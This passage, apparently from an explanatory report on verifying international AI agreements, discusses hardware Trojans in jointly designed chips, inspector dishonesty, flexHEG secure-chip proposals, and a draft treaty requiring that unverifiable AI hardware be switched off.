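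Rivals who design a chip together can largely avoid this problem. Dorschel and colleagues say that designers can identify the lookalike gates in advance and leave them out, with almost no effect on the chip's size or speed. Their study covers only an attacker who swaps one standard gate for another. A foundry could also change the chemical treatment of individual transistors, which ordinary images may not show. Dorschel and colleagues see no practical defence against a foundry that can do anything it likes, so rivals probably need to combine destructive inspection with joint staffing, which at least limits what the foundry can do unobserved.

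An inspector might also lie. A state that wanted to leave the agreement could claim to have found a Trojan in a chip it had just destroyed. The two sides would need to keep other chips from the same batch under joint seal so that they could examine them together.

### How close the AI proposals are

Petrie and colleagues say a sufficiently secure flexHEG could take several years to develop. They suggest that states could begin with the security features already in commercial AI chips, destructively examine some of those chips, and later replace them with a jointly designed device. Aarne and Petrie argue that even imperfect supervision of the factory would probably lead attackers to try something easier, such as tampering with devices after delivery. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it on a real production line.

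Both flexHEG reports accept that even if the device were trustworthy, any state with its own advanced factories could make AI chips without it, and that inspectors would have to monitor those factories too. The states would also need to register the many ordinary AI chips that already exist. Whoever controlled the rules on these devices would have power over much of the world's computing, which is a considerable political risk. Petrie and colleagues would limit that power by requiring several major states to approve each rule, or by using devices that could report on their owners' activities but not block them.

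States that wanted an agreement sooner would have to manage without a shared chip. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires owners to switch off any AI hardware whose use nobody can verify, and inspectors to confirm in person that it stays off. That would be expensive for the owners, but inspectors would not have to trust anyone's chip to see that a data centre has no power.
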